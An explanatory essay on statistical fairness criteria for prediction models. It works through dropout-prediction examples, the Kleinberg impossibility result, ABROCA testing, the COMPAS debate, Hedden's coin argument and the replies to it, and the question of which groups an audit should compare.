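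Suppose the college lowers group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping 80% of flags correct. The model can wrongly flag only 30 of the 600 students who stay, which allows just 120 correct flags. It would miss 280 of group A's 400 dropouts, or 70%, compared with 20% in group B. A better model would not remove the conflict. If a new model caught the same 320 dropouts in group A with only 30 wrong flags, group A's error rates would match group B's, but 91% of group A's flags would be correct, compared with 80% of group B's.

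The conflict is mild when base rates are close. With the same precision and false negative rate, base rates of 22% and 20% would give false positive rates of 5.6% and 5%.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, without any threshold. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly, three conditions cannot all hold: the scores are calibrated within each group, the students who drop out have the same average score in both groups, and the students who stay also have the same average score in both groups.

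If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of dropouts and y that of students who stay. Then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0. In the running example, if dropouts in both groups averaged a score of 0.7, students who stayed would have to average 0.2 in group A and 0.075 in group B.

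Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so settling for approximate equality doesn't help much. The result holds however the scores are produced, so a panel of human advisers estimating each student's risk would face the same conflict. The theorems don't establish which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues didn't recommend one. Under the working definition, "this model is biased" is therefore incomplete until the speaker names the measure.

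### Comparing groups at every threshold

Error rates and precision also depend on the threshold, which developers often don't know when they test a model. A college might flag 5% of students for expensive one-to-one tutoring and 40% for a reminder email. Gardner and colleagues introduced ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area) to compare groups without choosing a threshold. It is the area between the two groups' ROC curves:

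ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx

ROC_A(x) is the share of group A's dropouts that the model catches when its false positive rate in that group is x. The formula adds up the distance between the curves across all false positive rates, so it equals 0 when the curves are identical.

Comparing only the areas under the two curves is simpler but can miss differences that cancel out. Suppose group A's curve is 0.1 higher over the left half of the graph and group B's is 0.1 higher over the right half. The areas are then equal, even though the model's performance differs between the two groups of students at almost every threshold. ABROCA measures the area between the curves regardless of which is higher, so it gives 0.1.

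The same feature means that an ABROCA value doesn't show which group is worse off. A value of 0 also doesn't rule out other gaps, because two groups can share a ROC curve and still have different error rates if the college's threshold falls at different points along it. Like AUC, ABROCA depends only on the order of scores, so it would also miss a model that overstated every risk in one group by half.

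Gardner and colleagues tested the measure on 44 online courses. They rebuilt five models from two earlier studies. Each model used a student's first three weeks of activity to predict whether the student would last until the final week. The researchers trained the models on data from about 3.1 million students and tested them on about 1.1 million students from the latest run of each course. The courses did not supply students' gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names and left out students whose names were ambiguous.

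Average ABROCA between men and women ranged from 0.018 to 0.035 across the five models. The model with the smallest gap was the least accurate, with an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Poor accuracy can produce a small gap, since a model that guesses at random for everyone has an ABROCA of 0. But the most accurate model, a decision tree with an AUC of 0.72, had a smaller average gap (0.028) than three of the others. Across all courses and models, accuracy and ABROCA were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so in these data developers did not have to accept a larger gap to get a more accurate model. Gaps tended to be larger in courses where men made up either a very large share of the students or less than about 45%.

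One business course shows why the threshold matters. One model's curves for men and women met at four points. An evaluator comparing error rates at any of those points would have found no gap, but the curves were well apart over much of the rest of the range.

### Gaps that arise by chance

Chance can push one group's accuracy above or below another's, so over many samples these differences average out. But ABROCA can't be negative, so if the groups' true ROC curves are identical, chance can only raise it. Borchers and Baker (2024) measured this effect in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. They simulated two equally large groups for whom a model worked equally well, with a true AUC of 0.8 in both, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

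| Students in the test data | Median ABROCA with no true gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

Values rose further when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, and rose most when both did. This kind of imbalance is common in dropout data.

An ABROCA of 0.03, close to the averages Gardner and colleagues found, therefore means little in a test of 1,000 students. Their courses averaged about 25,000 test students, so chance is a less likely explanation for their results as a whole, though it may still explain the results in some small or lopsided courses.

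Researchers can estimate how large an ABROCA value chance alone would produce in their data. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposes a permutation test. The researcher calculates ABROCA for the real groups, then randomly shuffles the students' group labels and recalculates it. Shuffling removes any real connection between group and performance but keeps the groups the same size. After many repetitions, the share of shuffled values larger than the real one is the p-value. If it is below 5%, researchers conventionally call the gap statistically significant.

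A bootstrap interval instead shows how precise the estimate of the gap is. The researcher draws many new samples of students from the original data, allowing the same student to appear more than once, and calculates ABROCA for each. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because ABROCA is never negative, the interval can lie entirely above zero even when there is no real gap. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an audit of models that estimate what students have learned, therefore reports both the interval and the permutation test but relies on the test to decide whether a gap is significant.

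A permutation test can easily miss a real gap in a small sample. Borchers simulated how often the test would detect one, using the standard target of 80% of the time. With 1,000 students in the test data, half from each group, the test met that target only if the groups' true AUCs differed by at least 0.1, a large gap. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 students. When 90% of students belonged to one group or had the same outcome, even 2,000 were too few to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably. Studies of higher education rarely have more than 2,000 students in their test data, so many reports that a model showed no significant bias are weak evidence that it had none.

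### How large is "substantial"?

Baker and Hawn do not say how large a gap must be to count as substantial. Statistical significance doesn't show whether a gap is substantial, because it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. A gap that would ruin a small college's support programme may not be significant in that college's data, while a trivial gap may be significant in a national data set. Borchers does not propose a minimum for ABROCA either, but suggests that practitioners and policymakers set one based on the stakes and the cost of the help on offer.

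Error rates make that discussion easier because a college can convert them into numbers of students, which it can't do with an ABROCA of 0.03. In the worked example, the model wrongly flags 80 of the 600 students in group A who stay. At group B's rate, it would have flagged 30. The gap is 50 students, and people can argue about what it means for those 50 to get an unnecessary adviser call or rejection.

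Selection rates do have a fixed cutoff. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes up in discussions of American disparate impact law, one group's rate should be at least 80% of the other's. *Classification* gives this as a looser version of independence. In the running example, the flagging rates are 20% and 40%, a ratio of 0.5, which is well below 0.8.

The rule is simple to apply, but its result can depend on the choice of outcome. If a college flags 4% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio of flagging rates is 0.5, which fails. The ratio of the shares it does not flag is 96% to 98%, or 0.98, which passes. The rule also does not account for sample size. If an employer hires four of five applicants from one group and three of five from another, the ratio is 0.75, which fails because of a single decision. Most importantly here, the rule compares how often a model selects people from each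 group, not how often it is right about them, so it cannot show a gap in accuracy.

A more defensible approach is to decide before testing how large a gap would matter for the planned use, and then to collect enough data to detect it. The report can then give the size of the gap, its uncertainty and the number of people it affects. For very small groups, pooling data from several colleges may be the only way to get enough data.

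### The same conflict in educational testing

Researchers studying school and employment tests had met the same problem by the 1970s. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this research to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether admission and hiring tests discriminated unlawfully. In 1966 Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, proposed that a test is biased against a group if it consistently predicts results for that group that are too low, and biased in the group's favour if the predictions are consistently too high. She compared black and white students' scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, with their later grades at three colleges and found little sign of such bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

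Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet this standard and still select too few people from a group. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in every group. The dropout model from the worked example passes an equivalent check, since it flags 400 students in group A, where 400 drop out, and 200 in group B, where 200 drop out.

In the same year, Richard Darlington expressed these ideas as correlations, which showed how they conflict. Each definition allows a different correlation between group membership and test scores. Suppose actual success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores.

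| Definition | Allowed correlation between group and score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's (related to sufficiency) | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Group has no effect on scores among equally successful people (related to separation) | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Scores unrelated to group (related to independence) | 0 | 0 |

No test can satisfy the definitions in more than one row. The definitions also diverge as a test gets less accurate. If scores correlated with success at only 0.25, Cleary's definition would allow a correlation of 0.8 between group and score, while the definition related to separation would allow 0.05. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or group membership is unrelated to success. Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same two exceptions 45 years later.

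Other modern criteria also date from this period. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that the same share of the people who would succeed should be selected from each group, and Robert Linn described equal precision without endorsing it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick set out the full versions of separation and sufficiency for yes-or-no decisions. They rejected both on the grounds that they require unusual circumstances, though Hutchinson and Mitchell find a flaw in their reasoning.

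Several of these researchers concluded that choosing between definitions was a matter of values. Darlington wanted institutions to decide openly how much predictive accuracy they would give up for a more diverse intake. Petersen and Novick thought institutions should weigh the benefits and harms of each decision, including the social value of reducing disadvantage. In 1981, however, the United States Employment Service began without public debate to rank applicants only against others of their own ethnic group. The practice became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991.

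Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness largely stopped after 1976. Test designers turned to checking whether people of equal ability from different groups were equally likely to answer each question correctly, a method they still use. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that decades of research had produced no generally accepted way to determine whether a test is fair.

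## Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The argument about fairness criteria resumed in 2016, this time over COMPAS, a risk score that courts in many parts of the United States use when deciding on bail, sentencing and parole. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using facts such as earlier arrests but not race. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, counting a score of 5 or more as high risk.

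*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reports that COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who had no new arrest as high risk, or 45%, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23%. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants. ProPublica called the software biased against black people.

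Northpointe replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups, and ProPublica's own analysis partly supports this. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) found in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that, of the defendants COMPAS predicted would reoffend, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants did. Other researchers found that black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at roughly the same rate, so COMPAS was close to calibrated.

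Both sets of figures were correct because they came from dividing the same mistakes by different totals. The 805 black defendants are 45% of those with no new arrest, but only about 37% of those with a high-risk score. For white defendants, the two figures are 23% and about 41%. An imperfect score could not equalise both kinds of figure because the base rates differed (51% of black defendants had a new arrest, against 39% of white ones). However, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in ProPublica's data processing that raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted the precision figures but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

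The two sides therefore disagreed about what the figures meant. ProPublica's reasoning, which audits of other systems often follow, has this form:

1. The model makes a certain error more often against members of group A than against other people.
2. A difference of that kind wrongs the members of group A.
3. So the model is biased against group A.

Anyone with the data can check premise 1. Premise 2 is a moral claim, and it needs an argument of its own.

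### People, coins and rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) tests claims like premise 2 with a predictor that is plainly fair but has unequal error rates. Everyone in a population randomly receives a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses each coin's label as that person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

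Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Room A then gets 9 heads from the 0.75 coins and 1 from the 0.125 coins, while room B gets 6 from the 0.6 coins and 4 from the 0.4 coins. The base rate is therefore 10 in 20 in both rooms.

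In room A, the predictor flags 12 people as "heads", and 3 of them get tails. In room B, it flags 10, and 4 of them get tails. The other results follow from these counts.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Precision | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Share of unflagged people who got tails | 7 of 8 = 87.5% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
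| Share of all predictions that were wrong | 4 of 20 = 20% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Share of people flagged | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| People flagged ÷ people who got heads | 1.2 | 1 |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Of the eleven criteria Hedden lists from other researchers, this predictor meets only calibration, since coins labelled 0.6 land heads 60% of the time in any room. It violates the other ten, which are in the table. The gaps arise because room A's coins are mostly easy to predict, while everyone in room B has a coin close to 0.5. Unequal error rates can therefore arise without unfairness when one group has more borderline cases, as well as when base rates differ.

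Hedden argues that adding stakes would not make the example unfair. If prizes and penalties were attached to the predictions, the predictor would still not treat anyone worse for being in room B. The argument also works without coins. If loan applicants were split at random between two rooms, any well-calibrated model that predicts defaults may again violate all ten criteria, but no applicant would be worse off because of the room.

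Hedden does not claim that the case resembles COMPAS. Nobody has oppressed the people of room B, and being in room B does not change anyone's coin, whereas race affects both how people live and what appears in their records. Real groups with equal base rates probably also have more similar spreads of risk than the two rooms do. But one counterexample is enough to show that unequal error rates are not always unfair. They can still be evidence of unfairness, for example if they arise because a model relies on a proxy for race. An auditor who finds a gap has good reason to investigate, but the gap alone does not show bias.

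Long reaches a similar conclusion about false positive rates with an example about grading. A teacher has two sections of 30 students. Twenty papers in section 1 deserve an A and ten deserve a B, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. In both sections, 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct. The teacher gives ten Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and twenty in section 2, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2. Filbert, one of the four, complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section, because a B carried the same 20% risk of error in both.

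Filbert might answer that students who deserve the same grade should have the same chance of getting it. Loi and colleagues defend the general principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal statistical prospects of benefit or harm. Long accepts a similar principle when the facts are known. If we know that 150 people are suitable for a trip with 120 places, each should have the same 20% chance of missing out. But the teacher doesn't know who deserves an A and can only judge each paper on the evidence.

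I find Long's answer convincing for Filbert, whose paper would have received the same grade from the same teacher in either section, but less convincing for race. Someone who had grown up as a member of another race might have had a different arrest record, so asking what score the same record would have received leaves out part of the complaint.

### Replies to Hedden

In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues defend premise 2 against the counterexample. A coin's label describes only that coin, and one could work it out by tossing the coin many times. Nobody can release the same defendant many times to see how often they reoffend, so COMPAS has to rely on what other defendants did. Viganò and colleagues think this makes a moral difference. A driver whose insurance premium depends only on their own record pays for their own conduct, but if the insurer uses the accidents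 of other people of the same age, the driver pays partly for other people's conduct.

On this view, predicting from other people's data needs a justification because it fails to treat someone as an individual. Preventing serious harm may justify it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is also proportionate across groups, and equal error rates might make it so. Viganò and colleagues do not claim to have shown that any particular criterion is necessary. In a later summary under the same title, Hertweck (2023) accepts that Hedden's argument is correct and disputes only its relevance to most machine learning. Even that may concede too little, since Hedden's version with loan applicants does use other people's data, and still nobody in the rooms seems to be wronged.

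Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges calibration, the criterion that survived. Its defenders often say that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone, but each person belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for all of them. Hu imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. Calibration by race and age doesn't settle which of these figures is Emily's risk. Premise 2 has the same problem, because a group's higher error rate does not by itself show that any particular member faced a higher risk of error.

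The philosopher Benjamin Eva gives up both error rates and calibration and proposes "base rate tracking", under which differences between groups' average scores should match differences between their base rates. This rejects premise 2 as it stands and substitutes another statistic. Hedden's predictor passes, since the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. Hu objects that the averages can hide unfairness within a group. In Eva's example, a model overrates the risk of older drivers with good credit compared with younger ones, and underrates that of older drivers with bad credit. The two errors cancel out in the average, but the older drivers with good credit are still overrated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* adds that fairness sometimes means ignoring differences in risk, as when an airport screens everyone's bags.

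Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King weaken premise 2 instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal care. For COMPAS, the figures above imply roughly three false alarms for every two misses among black defendants, but three for every four among white defendants. This difference could mean that the tool's users are more willing to detain black people needlessly, or it could result from the different base rates. In Hedden's rooms the ratios are three to one and one to one, though nobody cares less about room B, so a difference in ratios can only be a reason to investigate further.

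Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, narrow premise 2. They argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising its predictions for others. The case for calling the model unfair is stronger if the lower accuracy results from past injustice. Hedden's example doesn't count against this version, because the people in room B are not a disadvantaged group and nobody could improve the predictions.

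This seems to me the most defensible form of the premise, though an auditor then has to find out whether a better model is possible as well as measure the gap. People will also disagree about what counts as an unreasonable compromise and which kind of accuracy matters. ProPublica itself reported that COMPAS had roughly the same overall error rate for black and white defendants, so COMPAS is unfair under the narrower premise only if false positives matter separately from overall accuracy.

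### Are models the right thing to judge?

Other critics object to the step from premise 2 to the conclusion. They accept that people are treated unfairly but deny that it makes sense to call the model unfair. Ben Green and Lily Hu argued in 2018 that treating a conflict between statistics as a conflict within fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) likewise argue that unfairness lies in how people use a model in a particular setting.

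In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) makes the fullest case that comparing error rates can miss other problems. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, and defendants might still have had no good way to challenge their scores. Vendors of hiring software have advertised that their products passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, they have not let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. Journalists found that one product scored the same video interview much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses.

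The effect of a score also depends on the people who use it. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment for bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Narayanan cites research that traced this to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups, so equalising the model's error rates would not have removed the difference.

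These are good reasons not to certify a system as fair on the basis of its error rates, but a buyer still has to choose a model. Suppose a college is comparing two dropout models, and its advisers, budget and rules will be the same whichever it buys. Both models miss 20% of the dropouts in group B. In group A, which has 400 dropouts, the first misses 20% and the second misses 35%, so the second would leave 60 more students without a call from an adviser. The college can choose the first model for that reason without deciding whether a model can be unfair in itself. Narayanan could agree, since his textbook with Barocas and Hardt treats such measures as diagnostics that can reveal discrimination in the wider system.

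Hedden would often rather leave a fair predictor alone and change the decisions or social conditions around it, but notes that a company selling software can usually change only the predictor. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, suggests asking separately whether predictions are fair and whether the resulting allocation is fair.

### When a flag brings help or stigma

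In the worked example from the first section, the model wrongly flagged 13.3% of the students in group A who stayed, compared with 5% in group B. It missed 20% of the dropouts in each group. Whether the difference in wrong flags is unfair depends largely on what happens to students who are flagged.

If a flag brings an offer of tutoring, a wrongly flagged student loses little and may gain something, so premise 2 fails for false positives. The students with a serious complaint are the dropouts the model missed, and it missed the same share of dropouts in both groups. Equalising false positive rates at the same precision would hurt group A, because the model would then miss 70% of that group's dropouts, as calculated earlier. Long gives a similar example about COMPAS. If a state used the scores to give money to people at high risk of arrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher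 threshold for black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

Now suppose that teachers can see the flags and expect less of flagged students, or that advisers steer those students away from difficult courses. A false flag then harms the student who gets it, and students in group A who would have stayed are more likely to get one. Premise 2 is much more plausible here, particularly if group A already faces low expectations.

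Even so, Long would set the threshold by the harm of each mistake rather than by the gap. In the earlier example, the threshold was 20% because a miss was four times as bad as a false flag. If stigma made a false flag twice as harmful for students in group A, their threshold would rise to 2 / (2 + 4), or 33%, while group B's stayed at 20%. Group A would then get fewer false flags, as ProPublica's reasoning would also recommend. But if the stigma fell on group B, Long's approach would raise group B's threshold and widen the gap. I think that is the right result, because it protects the students whom a false flag hurts most. This approach would require the college to find out what happens to students after a flag, and the law may not allow different thresholds for the two groups.

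The model makes as many false positives as false negatives in each group, so the ratio of these errors doesn't suggest unequal care. But the model is right about only 84% of group A, compared with 92% of group B. Lazar and Stone's account implies that the college should ask whether group A is disadvantaged and whether better data would help. Narayanan would question the choice to predict dropping out. A student who is failing and a student who plans to leave for a start-up may have the same risk of dropping out, but only the first is likely to benefit from academic help.

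### Equality by making the model worse

An organisation can always make error rates equal by predicting badly for everyone. Suppose Hedden's predictor ignored the labels and guessed at random. Its expected false positive and false negative rates would be 50% in both rooms. The expected number of wrong predictions would rise from 4 to 10 in room A and from 8 to 10 in room B. This closes the gap but leaves both groups worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Anyone who holds premise 2 without qualification has to say that guessing ended a wrong to the people in room B, even though it gave them more errors.

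Levelling down can also affect only the better-off group. The college could raise group B's false positive rate to 13.3% by flagging about 67 more group B students who would have stayed, but this wouldn't help group A. If the groups were competing for a fixed number of places, however, a mistake about a student in one group could free a place for a student in the other.

Real methods are less crude, but they can have some of the same effect. Developers can adjust a trained model's parameters or change its predictions afterwards until it meets a chosen criterion. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) points out that researchers have studied when a criterion is justified much more than whether the techniques for meeting it are moral. If a threshold already minimises expected harm, moving it to equalise error rates increases the total harm. This increase may be worth accepting when a disadvantaged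 group gains from the change, but it is hard to justify when no group does.

Lazar and Stone's version of premise 2 avoids the problem because it requires better predictions for the disadvantaged group, not just a smaller gap. An audit should therefore report each group's error rates as well as the difference between them. A model that misses 20% of dropouts in one group and 25% in the other is better for both groups than one that misses 40% in each, provided the two models flag the same number of students and are otherwise alike.

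## Which groups should be compared

An auditor has to choose groups before reporting their error rates, and that choice can produce almost any result. In the worked example, the model wrongly flagged 80 students in group A. An auditor could treat those 80 as a group and report a false positive rate of 100%. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that anyone could accuse any imperfect model of unfairness in this way. The accusation is empty because the 80 students were grouped only by the model's mistake. The definition of bias therefore needs a rule for which groups count.

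### Legal protection and past disadvantage

Auditors can take a list of groups to compare from discrimination law. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination on grounds that include sex, race, disability, religion, age and sexual orientation. American statutes and rulings going back to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protect similar groups. Findings about these groups may also matter in court. But legal lists differ between countries and can miss groups that a system treats unfairly, as the Toronto school case showed. Baker and Hawn give the further examples of rural students and children with a parent in the military.

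Another rule is to compare groups that have a history of disadvantage. A model that works badly for students whom schools have long served poorly adds to an existing injustice, which is why Lazar and Stone's account of unfairness refers to disadvantaged groups. This rule can give different results from the legal list. If a dropout model missed more men than women, the gap would need investigating under the legal list, because laws against sex discrimination protect both sexes. It might not count under a rule based on history, because men have no comparable history of exclusion from college. Such a rule would also miss a group that new software has only begun to disadvantage.

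### The non-malleability test

Baker and Hawn propose a rule that does not require a list or a history. Under their non-malleability test, a trait counts if neither the designer of a learning system nor a teacher can change it. The test excludes students who "game" a tutoring program, for example by clicking through its hints until the answer appears. The program may estimate these students' knowledge less accurately, but they chose to game it, and designers can make gaming harder. The test covers race, gender, native language, disability, age, family income, parents' education, where a student lives, and parents' work that forces a family to move often.

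Religion is a harder case because people can convert. No designer or teacher can change a student's religion, so it passes the test as Baker and Hawn word it. But their argument about gaming also relies on the student's own choice, so religion might fail by that reasoning. The test as worded gives the better answer, since nobody should have to change religion to get an accurate prediction. Baker and Hawn found no studies of bias against religious minorities in educational software when they reviewed the research.

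Native language passes the test easily, but fluency in the language of instruction does not, because improving it is part of a school's job. Reading ability fails for the same reason, but Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) still treat it as a question of fairness in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*. They studied 8,549 students who used MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program. Its predictions were about equally accurate on average for weaker and stronger readers, but biased for some individual skills. Weaker readers include many students who are still learning English or have a learning disability, so applying the test strictly could hide a problem for groups that do pass it.

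Disability also qualifies for comparison, although official records may not show who is disabled. Baker and Hawn describe a study of software that scored spoken English. The software was much less accurate for people who seemed to have a speech impairment but had not requested accommodations than for people who had requested them or had no apparent impairment. An auditor who used these requests to identify disabled people would have put the people scored least accurately in the non-disabled comparison group.

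### A tutor that moves slow learners on too soon

Speed of learning is the most difficult case for the test, because teachers and tutoring programs exist to help students learn faster. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, used simulated students to show how a program can treat slow learners unfairly. The program gives a student questions on one skill until it estimates a 95% chance that the student knows the skill, and then moves on. This method, called knowledge tracing, is common in tutoring software, including MATHia.

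In the simulation, a student either knows the skill or doesn't, and everyone starts without it. Each question gives slow learners a 5% chance of learning it and fast learners a 30% chance. Students who know the skill still get 20% of questions wrong, and students who don't know it get 20% right by guessing.

Doroudi and Brunskill fitted one model to 200 students, a mix of slow and fast learners. The model's learning rate was 9.6%, which is too high for the slow learners and too low for the fast ones. After ten questions, 40% of slow learners and 97% of fast learners would know the skill. Without using their answers, the model would estimate 66% for both groups.

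That overestimate makes the program more likely to treat lucky guesses as skill. Suppose it started marking answers only after those ten questions, and a slow learner got the next two right. The averaged model would put the chance that the student knew the skill at about 97%, so the program would move on. A model using the slow learners' true rate would put it at about 92%, and the student would get more practice.

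The researchers then tried several ways of deciding when a student should move on, testing each on 5,000 slow and 5,000 fast learners. The table gives the share of students who moved on without having learned the skill.

| When the program moves on | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone is 95% sure | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| A separate model for each type is 95% sure | 3.0% | 2.0% |
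| After three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% |
| After five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% |

Separate models nearly closed the gap, and Doroudi and Brunskill found that the remaining difference was not systematic. Requiring five right answers in a row also worked, but it gave students who had already learned the skill about ten unnecessary questions on average, twice as many as the single model did.

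Separate models did not help when the program was built on a wrong assumption about how people learn. In a second simulation, students improved gradually, but the program still treated a skill as either known or unknown. Even with separate models for slow and fast learners, slow learners had a 45% chance of getting the next question right when the program moved them on, compared with 56% for fast learners.

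These results come from simulated students, but real ones have shown a similar pattern. When Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced knowledge tracing in the 1990s, they reported that students who made many errors got too little practice and did worse on the test than the model predicted. However, giving everyone the same number of questions could easily be worse. In the first simulation, this would have required about 46 unnecessary questions per student to make the gap equally small.

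Doroudi and Brunskill call an outcome equitable if fast and slow learners reach the same level of knowledge, even if the slow learners take longer. By that standard the single model is unfair to slow learners, yet a strict reading of the non-malleability test would leave them out. Unlike students who game a program, they did nothing to cause the error, which came from the designer's decision to fit one average to everyone. A better test may be whether a student could reasonably be expected to avoid the model's mistake, rather than whether a teacher could change the trait. This would still exclude students who game the program, but it would include slow learners, weak readers and religious minorities. It is a less mechanical test because people can disagree about what is reasonable.

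### Categories that are too broad

An auditor comparing ethnic groups has to decide how finely to divide them. Baker and Hawn ask why researchers treat Japanese Americans, Cambodian Americans and Indian Americans as one group, or all Latino students as another. These categories come largely from the US census and reflect political distinctions more than cultural ones. Baker and colleagues add that studies usually ignore the difference between recent immigrants and people whose families have lived in a country for generations.

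Broad categories can hide large gaps between the subgroups within them. Suppose 1,000 students in one category are going to drop out. The model misses 20% of the 900 who belong to its largest subgroup and 60% of the other 100. Overall it misses 240 students, or 24%. If it also misses 24% of dropouts in every other category, an audit that compares only the broad categories will find no gap.

Baker and Hawn think many educational data sets are now large enough for finer comparisons but lack the finer labels. A large university's own records may be large enough, but most data sets that researchers share are not. Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics*, examined 172 open data sets and found a median of 478 students among those that gave a number. Splitting 478 students into a dozen ethnic groups would leave about 40 in each, even if the groups were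 equal in size.

### Gaps that appear only in combinations

A model can also treat each broad group equally and still fail people who belong to two of them. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a model gives a positive prediction to all black men and all white women, and to nobody else. If the four combinations are equally common, half of each race and half of each sex get a positive prediction, but no black women or white men do.

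A less extreme version could occur with the dropout model. Suppose 400 students are going to drop out, 100 in each combination of race and sex. The table shows how many of them the model misses.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 200 = 30% |
| White | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 60 of 200 = 30% |
| Total | 60 of 200 = 30% | 60 of 200 = 30% | 120 of 400 = 30% |

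The model's false negative rate is five times as high for black women as for black men, but an auditor who compared only black students with white students, and then men with women, would find no difference in either comparison.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less clear-cut violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that later tests showed common techniques for making models fairer often equalise results for each trait alone but leave substantial gaps for combinations of traits. Baker and Hawn found too little research on such combinations in education.

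Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations. Dividing Yu and colleagues' 93,457 campus students among them would give an average of 91 students per combination, and many would have far fewer. If an auditor tested all 1,024 at the usual 5% significance level, about 51 would show a "significant" gap by chance even if the model had none.

Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a family of groups in advance, such as all those that a simple rule can define from a list of protected traits. They then give less weight to gaps in small groups:

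weighted gap = (group's share of the population) × (difference between the group's rate and the overall rate)

False negative rates are measured among the students who drop out. In the table, black women make up 25% of these students, and the model's false negative rate for black women is 20 percentage points above the overall rate, so the weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. A model passes if no group's weighted gap exceeds a limit the auditor has chosen.

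This weighting reduces false alarms, but it gives the smallest minorities the least protection. A group that made up 1% of dropouts and had the same 20-point gap would have a weighted gap of only 0.002.

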